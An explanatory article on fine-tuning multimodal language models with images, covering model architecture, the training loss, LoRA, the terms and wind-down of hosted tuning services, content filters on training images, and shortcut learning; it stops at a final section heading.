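# Vision fine-tuning of multimodal language models

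## How does a language model learn from images?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Vision fine-tuning trains such a model further on examples that include images. Organisations do this when the general version does poorly on a specialised job. For instance, Zhu, Gong and colleagues tuned several models to tell bird species apart, count objects, answer questions about medical images, transcribe text and read clocks (*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, 2025). The customer is the organisation that supplies the examples, the provider is the company that offers the model and the tuning service, and the base model is the model as the provider releases it.

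The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs an input with the desired answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Vision fine-tuning* defines vision fine-tuning as supervised fine-tuning with images among the inputs. Training gradually changes the very large collection of numbers that make up the model, called weights or parameters, so that the desired answers become more probable.

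### From photograph to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. An image has to be converted into vectors of the same length before the model can process it. Most current designs have three parts: a vision encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors; a projector, which converts those vectors to the language model's width; and the language model itself. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the open model LLaVA, an early and simple example of this design.

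According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 receives an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The resulting 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 patches, and the encoder computes a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so 256 vectors represent the whole image, each averaged over a block of 56 by 56 pixels.

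These vectors are still the wrong length for the language model. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the Gemma 3 encoder produces vectors of 1,152 numbers, while the language model in the 12-billion-parameter version has a width of 3,840. The projector converts each vector to the right length by multiplying it by a matrix of 1,152 by 3,840 weights, about 4.4 million compared with the encoder's 417 million. The results are image tokens. Matching the length is easy, but the projector's weights must also produce vectors that the language model can use, which requires training on images paired with text.

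The language model then handles image tokens much as it handles words. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the projected vectors enter the input sequence like the vector of any other token (summarized in *A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The model's self-attention mechanism lets each position in the sequence draw on information from other positions, so the representation of "cheese" in a question can include information from the part of the picture that shows the cheese. At the end of the sequence, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

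Newer models vary this design. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one image token, with further image features added inside the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family in which most sizes keep a vision encoder and allow a maximum of 70 to 1,120 image tokens per picture, depending on the setting. The 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder, so advice about whether to train one doesn't apply to it. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million weights maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly to vectors of the language model's width.

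### The training loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from the desired answer. For an image, a question and an answer, that number, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_before_t, image, question)

The desired answer is a sequence of tokens y, where y_t is the token at position t and y_before_t is all the answer tokens before it. The vertical bar means "given", so p(…) is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token when its input contains the image, the question and the correct beginning of the answer. The sum Σ runs over every position in the answer. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the minus sign makes the loss grow as the model assigns less probability to the correct token. A correct token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability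 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Liu and colleagues write the same quantity as a product of probabilities, and taking the negative logarithm turns their product into this sum. Zhu and colleagues use the loss in the form above but leave the question implicit. They also mention "teacher forcing", which means that during training the input at each position contains the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else.

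The training loss is computed only on the answer, although the input also includes the image and the question. In LLaVA, the loss covers the assistant's answers and the marker that ends them, and *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that models of this type are generally supervised only on text outputs. The training signal about the image is therefore indirect. If every photograph of one cheese in a customer's file shows the same wooden board, a model can lower its loss by responding to the board, and the loss does not distinguish this from recognising the cheese.

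### One training record, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) illustrates the format for fine-tuning GPT-4o on images with a record that has four parts: an instruction that the assistant identifies uncommon cheeses, the question "What is this cheese?", a link to a photograph, and the desired answer, "Danbo". OpenAI has since begun to wind down the service.

The training software fetches the photograph and converts it to image tokens. At the low-detail setting, OpenAI represents an image of any size as 85 tokens. The software also converts the text to tokens and puts everything into one sequence. Suppose that "Danbo" splits into "Dan" and "bo". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "Dan" a probability of 0.02, "bo" a probability of 0.5 once "Dan" is in place, and the end marker 0.9. The loss is then 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.11, or 4.71.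 Most of it comes from the first token, which determines which cheese the model names.

Next, the software calculates how much a small change in each trainable weight would change the loss. It starts with the scores at the end of the model. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the correct token is that token's probability minus one, here −0.98. For any other token, the derivative is the token's probability. If the first token of "Gouda" had a probability of 0.30, its derivative is +0.30. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the score for "Dan" strongly and lowering the score for "Gouda" somewhat. The software then uses the chain rule to work back through the layers and calculate the derivative for every trainable weight. The full set of these derivatives is the gradient.

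The weights then move against the gradient. *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tuning methods, gives the new weights as the old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient, with a mask that sets the change to zero for frozen weights. The learning rate is a small constant, 0.00002 in LLaVA's main training run. At that rate, a weight with a gradient of 0.5 would fall by 0.00001 under the plain rule, though common optimisers rescale the step. After one update, the loss on the Danbo record might drop from 4.71 to 4.45.

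The software combines the gradients of a batch of records before each update and goes through the whole file several times. LLaVA's run went through 158,000 examples three times in batches of 32, which comes to roughly 14,800 updates. A test on pictures outside the training file is needed to tell whether the model recognises Danbo or has only fitted certain photographs of Danbo, because the training loss cannot distinguish the two.

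### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning applies this rule to all of the weights, which takes a lot of memory and storage for large models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that full training of GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters, took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, and that every tuned copy would fill another 350 gigabytes of storage. The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added weights.

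Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through the model. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The narrow dimension they share is the rank, r. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model starts out identical to the base model. BA can shift the output of W along at most r independent directions.

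The saving is easy to count. For one matrix LoRA trains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. Take a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

| What the training changes | Trained parameters | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA at rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| LoRA at rank 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.25% |
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% |

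Applying LoRA at rank 4 to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 cut the file needed for a customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and swap these small additions in and out for different customers. It can also add BA permanently to W, so that the tuned model runs no slower than the original. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, says in its documentation, *Supervised Fine Tuning*, that it uses LoRA to tune vision models.

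Hu and colleagues conjectured that so small an addition is enough because the change a task requires has a low rank to begin with. When they adapted two of GPT-3's attention matrices, it scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64 on a test of turning questions into database queries. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the one the model was trained on. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a tuning dataset holds perhaps a megabit or a gigabit of information, so it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record it. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the laboratory's experiments, relays the finding that well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*,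 found that the two methods produce weight matrices with markedly different structures, so equal scores do not make them interchangeable.

*Read Before You Use* (2026) used a typical LoRA setup to tune a finished vision model. Its supervised stage trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL at rank 16 on 6,722 examples. It added LoRA weights only to the language model and kept the vision encoder and projector frozen. The best choice of parts to train depends as much on what the model forgets as on what it learns.

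### Tuning, prompting and retrieval

A customer with cheeses to identify could also leave the weights unchanged, for example by putting twenty labelled photographs in the prompt before the new one. This requires no training run, and the customer can change the examples at any time. But the examples take up space in every request. At Gemma 3's rate, twenty photographs add 5,120 image tokens. The results can also be unreliable. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-3's performance with examples in the prompt depended heavily on how the prompt was written, and that fine-tuning did significantly better. GPT-3 is an old model without vision, though, and the gap may be smaller today.

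The other option is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents or images at run time and places them in the model's input, or the model itself calls a search tool. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL on examples of image and text search so that it would look up unfamiliar things instead of answering from its weights. Retrieval suits facts that change, because adding a new cheese, for example, requires a new catalogue entry but no further training.

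A prompt or a retrieved document affects only the request that contains it, while tuning affects every request the model handles afterward, with no need for examples in the input. Even requests that have nothing to do with cheese are affected, because the product BA acts on every input vector. The methods can also be combined. For example, a customer can tune a model to make better use of the documents that a search returns.

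### What the developer has already trained

A customer's fine-tuning run comes at the end of a much longer series of training runs. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, starting from an existing encoder and an existing language model. In the first stage, they trained only the projector, using 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on the 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning. This second stage is visual instruction tuning in the original sense, and it was meant to give the model a general ability to follow instructions about pictures.

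Developers now train on much larger datasets. Qwen Team pre-trained Qwen3-VL in four stages on about 2.2 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on about 1.2 million supervised samples. Distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) came next, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without prescribing their wording. A third of the supervised samples contained only text, and the pre-training data also included text to preserve the model's language ability. The 6,722 examples in *Read Before You Use* equal about half a percent of the number of supervised samples. A customer's file may contain only one kind of picture and one form of answer, and the customer rarely has the developer's data to mix back in.

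Developer training also includes safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests (for example, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and otherwise behave acceptably. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved with GPT-5 from all-or-nothing refusals towards answers that give as much help as its safety policy permits. Both kinds of behaviour depend on the model's weights, so a customer's later tuning can change either one.

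## What can customers adapt, and on which services?

A hosted tuning service trains the model on the provider's computers. The customer uploads a file of examples, pays for the run, and receives the name of a tuned model, which it can call over the internet like any other model from that provider. The customer does not receive the weights.

OpenAI's vision fine-tuning service is well documented but closing. OpenAI launched it on 1 October 2024 for a single version of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down that version and every model tuned from it.

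### What the training file can change

Customers control what the model learns mainly through the desired answer in each example. They can try to teach anything they can show in a picture and write down as text, including new visual categories, such as cheeses or machine faults, and a fixed output format, such as a form with the same fields every time. OpenAI recommends vision fine-tuning for classifying images and for correcting failures to follow complicated instructions. Some early customers had more elaborate tasks. Coframe, which builds tools for improving websites, used images of web pages and their code to train GPT-4o to write the next section of a page in a matching style.

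Localisation, which means stating where in a picture something is, takes more preparation. OpenAI doesn't allow images in the answers, so a customer has to train the model to give the position as text instead of outlining the object in the photograph. In *We've added support for vision fine-tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a respondent who appears to work for OpenAI suggests listing each object as coordinates and a label, for example (123, 456, horse). Two numbers mark a point, and a box around the horse would need four. The respondent says that the models "aren't great at spatial reasoning" but that tuning has improved them dramatically. One difficulty is that the training loss treats coordinates as ordinary tokens. If the correct number is 123, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 124 or on 900, although 124 is nearly right.

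Customers can also choose how much detail the model receives from each training image. At the low setting, OpenAI shrinks the image to 512 by 512 pixels. A road sign 40 pixels across in a street photograph 4,000 pixels wide would shrink to about 5 pixels, too few for the model to learn to read it from any number of examples.

A training file may contain up to 50,000 examples with images, with at most 10 images per example and 10 megabytes per image. Text-only examples don't count towards the 50,000. Customers can either link to the images or embed them in the file as text. Links must be publicly accessible, so a company with confidential images would normally embed them.

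### What the provider keeps

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes how much control customers have over training. They can set the batch size, the number of passes through the training file, a multiplier for the learning rate, and a seed that makes a run roughly repeatable. They can mark some of the assistant's messages so that training ignores them. They can also train an already tuned model further, or return to one of the last three saved versions if the final one fits the training examples too closely.

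Microsoft says it trains with LoRA, but its list of settings includes neither the rank nor the layers that receive the added weights. Customers therefore can't choose whether to train the vision encoder.

The provider also controls the software around the weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Those models were untuned, but a tuned model depends on the provider's image processing in the same way.

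Some customers have lost image input. According to *Fine-tuned Model Vision Capabilities Lost* (2026), another forum thread, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 that had accepted images in late January 2026 began to reject them within about a week. Several users reported the same error, while a tuned GPT-4o still worked. OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-4o for vision fine-tuning, so these customers had apparently relied on a feature that OpenAI never documented. One of them protested in the thread that image input had worked from the start and that Microsoft documents it for the same model.

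Finally, the provider decides which images customers may train on and whether they may use the resulting model. OpenAI runs safety tests on each finished model and blocks any that fail too many.

### The exclusion of people

OpenAI scans customers' images before training and drops any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In 2025, Microsoft told customers to remove images with people, faces or CAPTCHAs because it could not yet tune models on them.

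This rules out many ordinary uses. A dermatology clinic can't use photographs in which a patient is recognisable as a person. A clothing retailer can't use pictures of models wearing its clothes, and a shop that wants to monitor its shelves has to remove every picture with a shopper in it. Customers also can't train a model to describe the people around a blind user or to read sign language, since both require images of people. OpenAI's launch announcement suggested uses in autonomous vehicles, smart cities and medical image analysis, but customers could pursue only part of each. For instance, they could train a model to recognise traffic signs but not pedestrians. Medical scans and microscope slides may pass the filter, but OpenAI's guide doesn't specify how the filter treats an X-ray of a hand.

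The exclusion of pictures with people applies to the training file, but a tuned model may still be given such pictures in use. A shelf-monitoring model tuned only on empty aisles could do worse when the aisles are busy, so the customer would need to test it separately on pictures that include shoppers.

Customers on the forum also reported rejections of manga illustrations and, in *Vision Finetuning failure*, of Pokémon cartoons. The apparent OpenAI employee explained that cartoon people count as people because even these could enable "some pretty problematic use cases", but didn't specify any. OpenAI made exceptions for customers at a high "trust tier". In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the employee added that OpenAI grants this status after reviewing the intended use, and that customers can't buy it. According to the employee, OpenAI drops images instead of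 blurring the faces because blurring more often causes tuned models to perform poorly for reasons that the customer can't see.

### Wrongful rejections

Many complaints concern images that appear to have no people in them. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 reported that the filter wrongly flagged almost 80% of the pictures of industrial settings they were using for tuning, but later apparently found human faces in the pictures. Another participant counted about 100 wrongful rejections among 22,000 images, or roughly 0.5%.

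Technical faults cause some of the rejections. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer with a file of 9,443 examples had 1,730 examples with images rejected. The customer said most of the images were photographs of plants. OpenAI listed children, faces, people, inaccessible links and invalid formats as the reasons, but did not specify which applied to each image. If the 1,730 were all the examples with images, as the customer's figures suggest, any training on the rest of the file would have used only text.

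On Microsoft's service, Hassan K (2025) received a more detailed count of skipped files for a set of engineering documents and pictures of equipment. The system skipped 889 files as not being images and 35 as too large. It flagged 131 as CAPTCHAs, 6 as containing faces and 1 as containing people, so the content rules accounted for 138 of the 1,062 skipped examples, or 13%. The customer disputed the classifications and said the files opened normally. The job failed because Microsoft allowed no more than 200 skipped examples.

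The filter may mistake other images for CAPTCHAs, because many technical drawings and handwriting samples also have distorted letters on a plain background. One developer could not tune a model to read doctors' prescriptions because the filter flagged the handwriting as CAPTCHAs. The filter's behaviour may also have changed over time. In a reply to Ah Kun's *Azure OpenAI fine-tuning with image fails but no details given in logs* (2025), a customer reported that most of a set of images were flagged as CAPTCHAs, although the same set had caused no problems a month earlier.

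These forum posts don't give a reliable error rate, because people mostly post on a support forum when they have a problem, and nobody independent checked their images. But the apparent OpenAI employee acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly, and wished for "better precision" in separating harmful datasets from harmless ones. Customers also had no obvious way to check a file in advance. One tried OpenAI's public moderation tool and found that its categories, such as violence and harassment, didn't include faces, people or CAPTCHAs. The employee said that OpenAI had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse, which also made honest mistakes harder to correct.

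Even a low rejection rate can matter if the rejected images have something in common. For example, a customer might have 1,000 photographs of equipment, 50 of which show a type of control panel whose lettering resembles a CAPTCHA. If the filter rejects those 50, it removes only 5% of the images, but the model learns nothing about that panel.

### Ownership and use of the data

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that customers keep full ownership of their business data and that it does not train its own models on the service's inputs or outputs without explicit permission. It also promised that tuned models "remain entirely under your control".

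The first two commitments are fairly clear. The promise of control is weaker than it sounds, since the customer can't download the model, run it elsewhere or keep it after the base model shuts down. The terms also allow OpenAI to process the data to provide the service, and it scans the images before training and monitors how customers use the tuned models. A promise not to train other models on the data doesn't cover whether the tuned model itself could reveal it.

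Microsoft's standard training option runs in the customer's chosen region and guarantees that the data stays there. A cheaper global option copies the data and the model weights to whichever region has spare capacity. The cheapest option uses idle machines and doesn't guarantee where the data goes. A hospital or public authority that must keep its records in one country would therefore need the standard option.

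### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it closed the service to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI told developers in an email, quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that existing tuned models would run until it deprecated their base models.

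In early August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page did not yet list gpt-4o-2024-08-06 among the models due to close. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. That gave customers three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI confirms that fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models, so a customer who trains a vision model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date through OpenAI's sales team.

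*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gives its reasons. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that it therefore sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for working with AI agents and so has some commercial interest in the conclusion that customers should improve the software around a model instead of the model itself.

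Prices support the argument about cost. At launch, a tuned GPT-4o cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-4o, accepts images and costs $0.10 and $0.50 for the same amounts. Even if added instructions and examples made a customer's prompt twenty times as long, the input would cost about half as much as with the tuned GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because models can use different numbers of tokens for the same picture.

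The argument about ability is less complete for images, because the quoted passage mentions only skills like following a format, which is different from recognising an unusual cheese. The fall in demand is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's guide never listed a model for vision fine-tuning newer than a GPT-4o version from August 2024, and the last new fine-tuning feature in its changelog dates from June 2025. Some customers may have left because newer untuned models were better than the old model they were allowed to tune, and it is unknown whether they would have paid to tune a newer one. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer complained about how few models were available for tuning, and another guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, but neither had inside information.

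OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available on 22 October 2026, uses GPT-6 Luna to answer up to 400 questions per request about text and images, with answers of a type set in advance. A customer that tuned GPT-4o only to sort pictures into categories could instead describe the categories in the questions. This would help with categories the model already recognises, but it doesn't use training examples to update the model's weights.

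### Other services

Microsoft's service is the closest substitute for OpenAI's, since it offers the same models and accepts the same kind of file. NandiniMuralidharan (2024) announced image tuning there seven weeks after OpenAI's launch, in *Announcing New Fine-Tuning Capabilities with Images on Azure OpenAI Service*. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Microsoft also let customers tune open models from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, but only on text. GPT-5 was available for text tuning in a private preview.

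Existing customers have somewhat more time with Microsoft than with OpenAI. Microsoft promised in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. New customers had to join by the end of March 2026. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promised that customers could train until it retires the base model and use their tuned models for another year. It charges an hourly fee for each tuned model a customer keeps available, whether or not anyone uses it.

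According to Sawers, Google still offers tuning of its Gemini models through its cloud platform Vertex AI, and Amazon offers tuning of Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. He gives no source and does not mention images, so his claim does not establish that either service can replace OpenAI's for visual work. Fireworks AI offers a tuning service for open vision models that runs the training for customers.

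| Option | Models for image tuning | Method | Training images of people | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Supervised | Excluded, with exceptions after review | New jobs end 6 January 2027; model shuts down 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Supervised or preference training, with LoRA | Excluded as of 2025 | GPT-4o training promised to existing customers only until end of September 2026; tuned versions run until 31 March 2027 |
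| Google Vertex AI | Gemini, with image support unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Tuning offered as of May 2026, according to Sawers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude, with image support unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Tuning offered as of May 2026, according to Sawers |
| Fireworks AI | Open vision models | Supervised, with LoRA | Unconfirmed | Hosted service |
| The customer's own computers | Open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 | Any | The customer decides, within the law and the model's licence | No shutdown date for a downloaded copy |

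### Tuning an open-weight model

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Sawers points out that OpenAI's decision doesn't affect customers who tune these models with LoRA or with QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

A customer that does the fine-tuning itself can do most of what a hosted service doesn't allow. It can choose the rank and the layers, decide whether to train the vision encoder, and examine the weights before and after training. It can keep its images on its own computers. No provider filters the training data, so a hospital can use patients' photographs with their permission, and an engineering firm doesn't lose drawings that a filter mistakes for CAPTCHAs. The customer can also keep the tuned model for as long as it has hardware to run it. This matters when a regulator or client has approved a particular version,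 because being forced to switch models would mean testing everything again.

Hardware is the most visible cost. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. A common setup for full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight. That comes to 128 gigabytes, more than most single graphics cards have. LoRA avoids most of this extra memory because it needs gradients and averages only for the small matrices it adds. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in four bits each, which reduces them to about 4 gigabytes. These figures exclude the memory for the calculation's intermediate results, which grows with the number of image tokens.

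A customer that trains a model on its own computers also needs people who can choose the settings and notice when a run has gone wrong. A hosted service supplies default settings, checks the file format and keeps the finished model running. Without one, the customer must do all of this itself, and also find and fix faults such as the image-encoding bug that OpenAI repaired in September.

With an open-weight model, the customer also becomes responsible for the content. OpenAI's exclusion of images of people blocks legitimate work, but it also prevents customers from training on photographs of people who never agreed to it. Customers who tune an open-weight model have to check permissions themselves, remove images they have no right to use and decide who may have access to the tuned model. No one tests its behaviour unless the customer does so or pays someone else to.

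A customer leaving OpenAI can take its training file but not the tuned weights. After some reformatting, it can reuse the images, the questions and any answers its own staff wrote. It then has to train and test the new base model, since a file that worked well for GPT-4o may have been correcting mistakes that the new model doesn't make.

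## How does fine-tuning on images differ from fine-tuning on text?

Fine-tuning on images uses the same loss and update rule as fine-tuning on text. It differs because an image contains far more than its answer mentions, and because images pass through parts of the model that text does not.

### Short answers and shortcuts

OpenAI's *Vision Fine-tuning on GPT-4o for Visual Question Answering* describes a fine-tuning run on 150 images of books, with 721 question-answer pairs. In a typical record, the question asks for a book's title and the desired answer is that title. The instructions tell the model to look for the relevant areas of the cover, but the record doesn't say where they are, so the model has to learn from the answers which image tokens matter. OpenAI says that tuning can teach a model to do this, and that it seems to work best when later questions and images resemble the training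 data.

A question about a long contract poses a similar problem in text, but the answer often shares words with the relevant clause, which helps to connect the two. The word "Danbo" has no such overlap with any patch of a photograph.

The model may therefore learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training file but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff scan most of the sick patients with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner, so the mark appears on 450 of the 500 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 of the 500 without. A model that uses only the mark gets 900 of the 1,000 right. The mark is also easier to learn than the signs of pneumonia, which are faint and varied, because it always looks the same. As the model becomes more confident on those 900 records,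 their gradients shrink, so they do little more to teach it what pneumonia looks like. At another hospital, where every machine prints the mark, the model would report pneumonia in every patient.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) documents a shortcut in a text puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. A fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with those names and none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but accepted only the old words as answers, and the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. When the researchers gave the moves random names in every training record, success with the numbered moves rose to 89%.

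The same approach works for images. A customer can photograph each cheese on several surfaces, then test the model on a Gouda placed on the board that usually holds the Danbo.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that supervised tuning on images of black playing cards made a model worse at the same game with red suits, although colour doesn't matter in the game. The model may have learned to rely on colour, but longer supervised tuning also made it worse at reading cards in general, which could also explain the result. The researchers suspect this happened because each answer contained many tokens of reasoning and few that named the cards, so the model may have fitted the reasoning at the expense of recognition.

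One remedy is to train the visual part more directly. *DV-SFT* (2026) adds a training signal for the image to the usual loss on the answer. For three base models, it reports better results than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, both on tasks like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones.

### Encoder, projector and language layers

A customer who controls the training can train or freeze the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. This gives seven combinations, not counting the choice of layers, ranks or learning rates. According to Huang and colleagues, the usual choice is to train the projector and selected layers of the language model.

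Each part limits what training the others can achieve. If the encoder produces nearly identical vectors for pictures of two cheeses, the later parts have little information to distinguish them. Training the encoder may make those vectors more distinct, but it also changes the vectors for every other picture. Training the language layers is less likely to disrupt the encoder's features, but it can change the model's answers to questions without images.

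Changing the learning rate and which parts of the model are trained doesn't always fix a failing run. When supervised tuning did badly on the card images, Chu and colleagues made ten more attempts with different settings, but none showed the strong improvement that reinforcement learning had produced.

### Resolution and cost

The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its words, but the number in an image depends largely on the resolution the customer chooses. That choice therefore affects the price of the training run.

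OpenAI's guide gives 85 tokens for an image at low detail but lists neither a training price nor a token count for high detail. The example below assumes $25 per million training tokens, as the 2024 price for GPT-4o, and 765 tokens for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The second figure follows if the software shrinks the image to 768 by 768 pixels, covers it with four tiles of 512 by 512, and counts 170 tokens per tile plus a fixed 85. Take 1,000 images, each with 65 tokens of text, and three passes through the file:

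| Training examples | Tokens per example | Tokens over three passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 65 | 195,000 | $4.88 |
| With a low-detail image | 150 | 450,000 | $11.25 |
| With a high-detail image | 830 | 2,490,000 | $62.25 |

The high-detail run costs about five and a half times as much as the low-detail one. Images repeated in the prompt also raise the cost. In OpenAI's book-cover tutorial, every record includes six worked examples, each with its own image, so one pass through the 721 records processes 5,047 images. Even at low detail, the images would come to about 429,000 tokens per pass, compared with 61,000 without the worked examples.

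The cheaper setting is a poor choice if shrinking the picture removes the detail that matters, as with the distant road sign. If a fine crack disappears, for example, the model can lower its loss only by using a shortcut or memorising the answer. A customer who knows where cracks form can crop a 512 by 512 pixel square around that spot, which keeps the full detail for 85 tokens. The customer then has to crop new pictures the same way when using the model.

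### Positions as text

If the desired answer is a box, given as the coordinates of two opposite corners, changing the image can make those coordinates wrong. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, limited their training images to 896 by 896 pixels and adjusted the boxes to match. A photograph of 1,792 by 1,344 pixels would shrink to half its width and height, so a box from (400, 200) to (800, 600) would become one from (200, 100) to (400, 300). Without the adjustment, the box would touch the edge of the object but cover none of it.

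Mirroring pictures is a common way to get more training examples from the same photographs, but it also requires changing the answers to match. In a picture 896 pixels wide, a box between 200 and 400 pixels from the left would move to between 496 and 696 pixels from the left. Any answer containing "left" or "right" would also need to change.

Lu and colleagues counted a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. This measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the result is 0.67 and the prediction counts as correct. An error of 40 pixels gives 0.43, which counts as wrong. Reinforcement learning can use this overlap as the score, while the supervised loss treats the coordinates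 as ordinary tokens.

### Checking the training images

Anyone can search a text file for a customer's name or a misspelt category in seconds. A name in a photograph is harder to find because it might be on a badge or an envelope. Software that reads text in images can find some names, but it may miss handwriting or text reflected in a window, and it doesn't recognise a confidential machine in the background.

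Wrong answers are also harder to find, because a reviewer has to look at the image to see that a cheese labelled "Danbo" is a Gouda. At ten seconds per image, checking the 50,000 images that OpenAI allows would take someone who can identify the cheeses about 139 hours. Some images are ambiguous even after a careful look. One book cover in OpenAI's tutorial has a title, a subtitle and an author called Penny Farthing Graphics, which a reader could mistake for part of the title. Two people labelling such covers might give different answers, and neither answer would look wrong in the text file.

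The base model can help decide which images to check first. Lu and colleagues had a lightly tuned model answer every training question eight times and sorted the examples by how often it was right. A customer could do the same and inspect the images that the model always gets wrong. Some will be difficult and others mislabelled. This won't catch a wrong label if the model makes the same mistake, and it won't find private details. Providers screen images for prohibited content, not wrong answers, so their screening doesn't replace the customer's own check.

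### Does training on text change what a model does with images?

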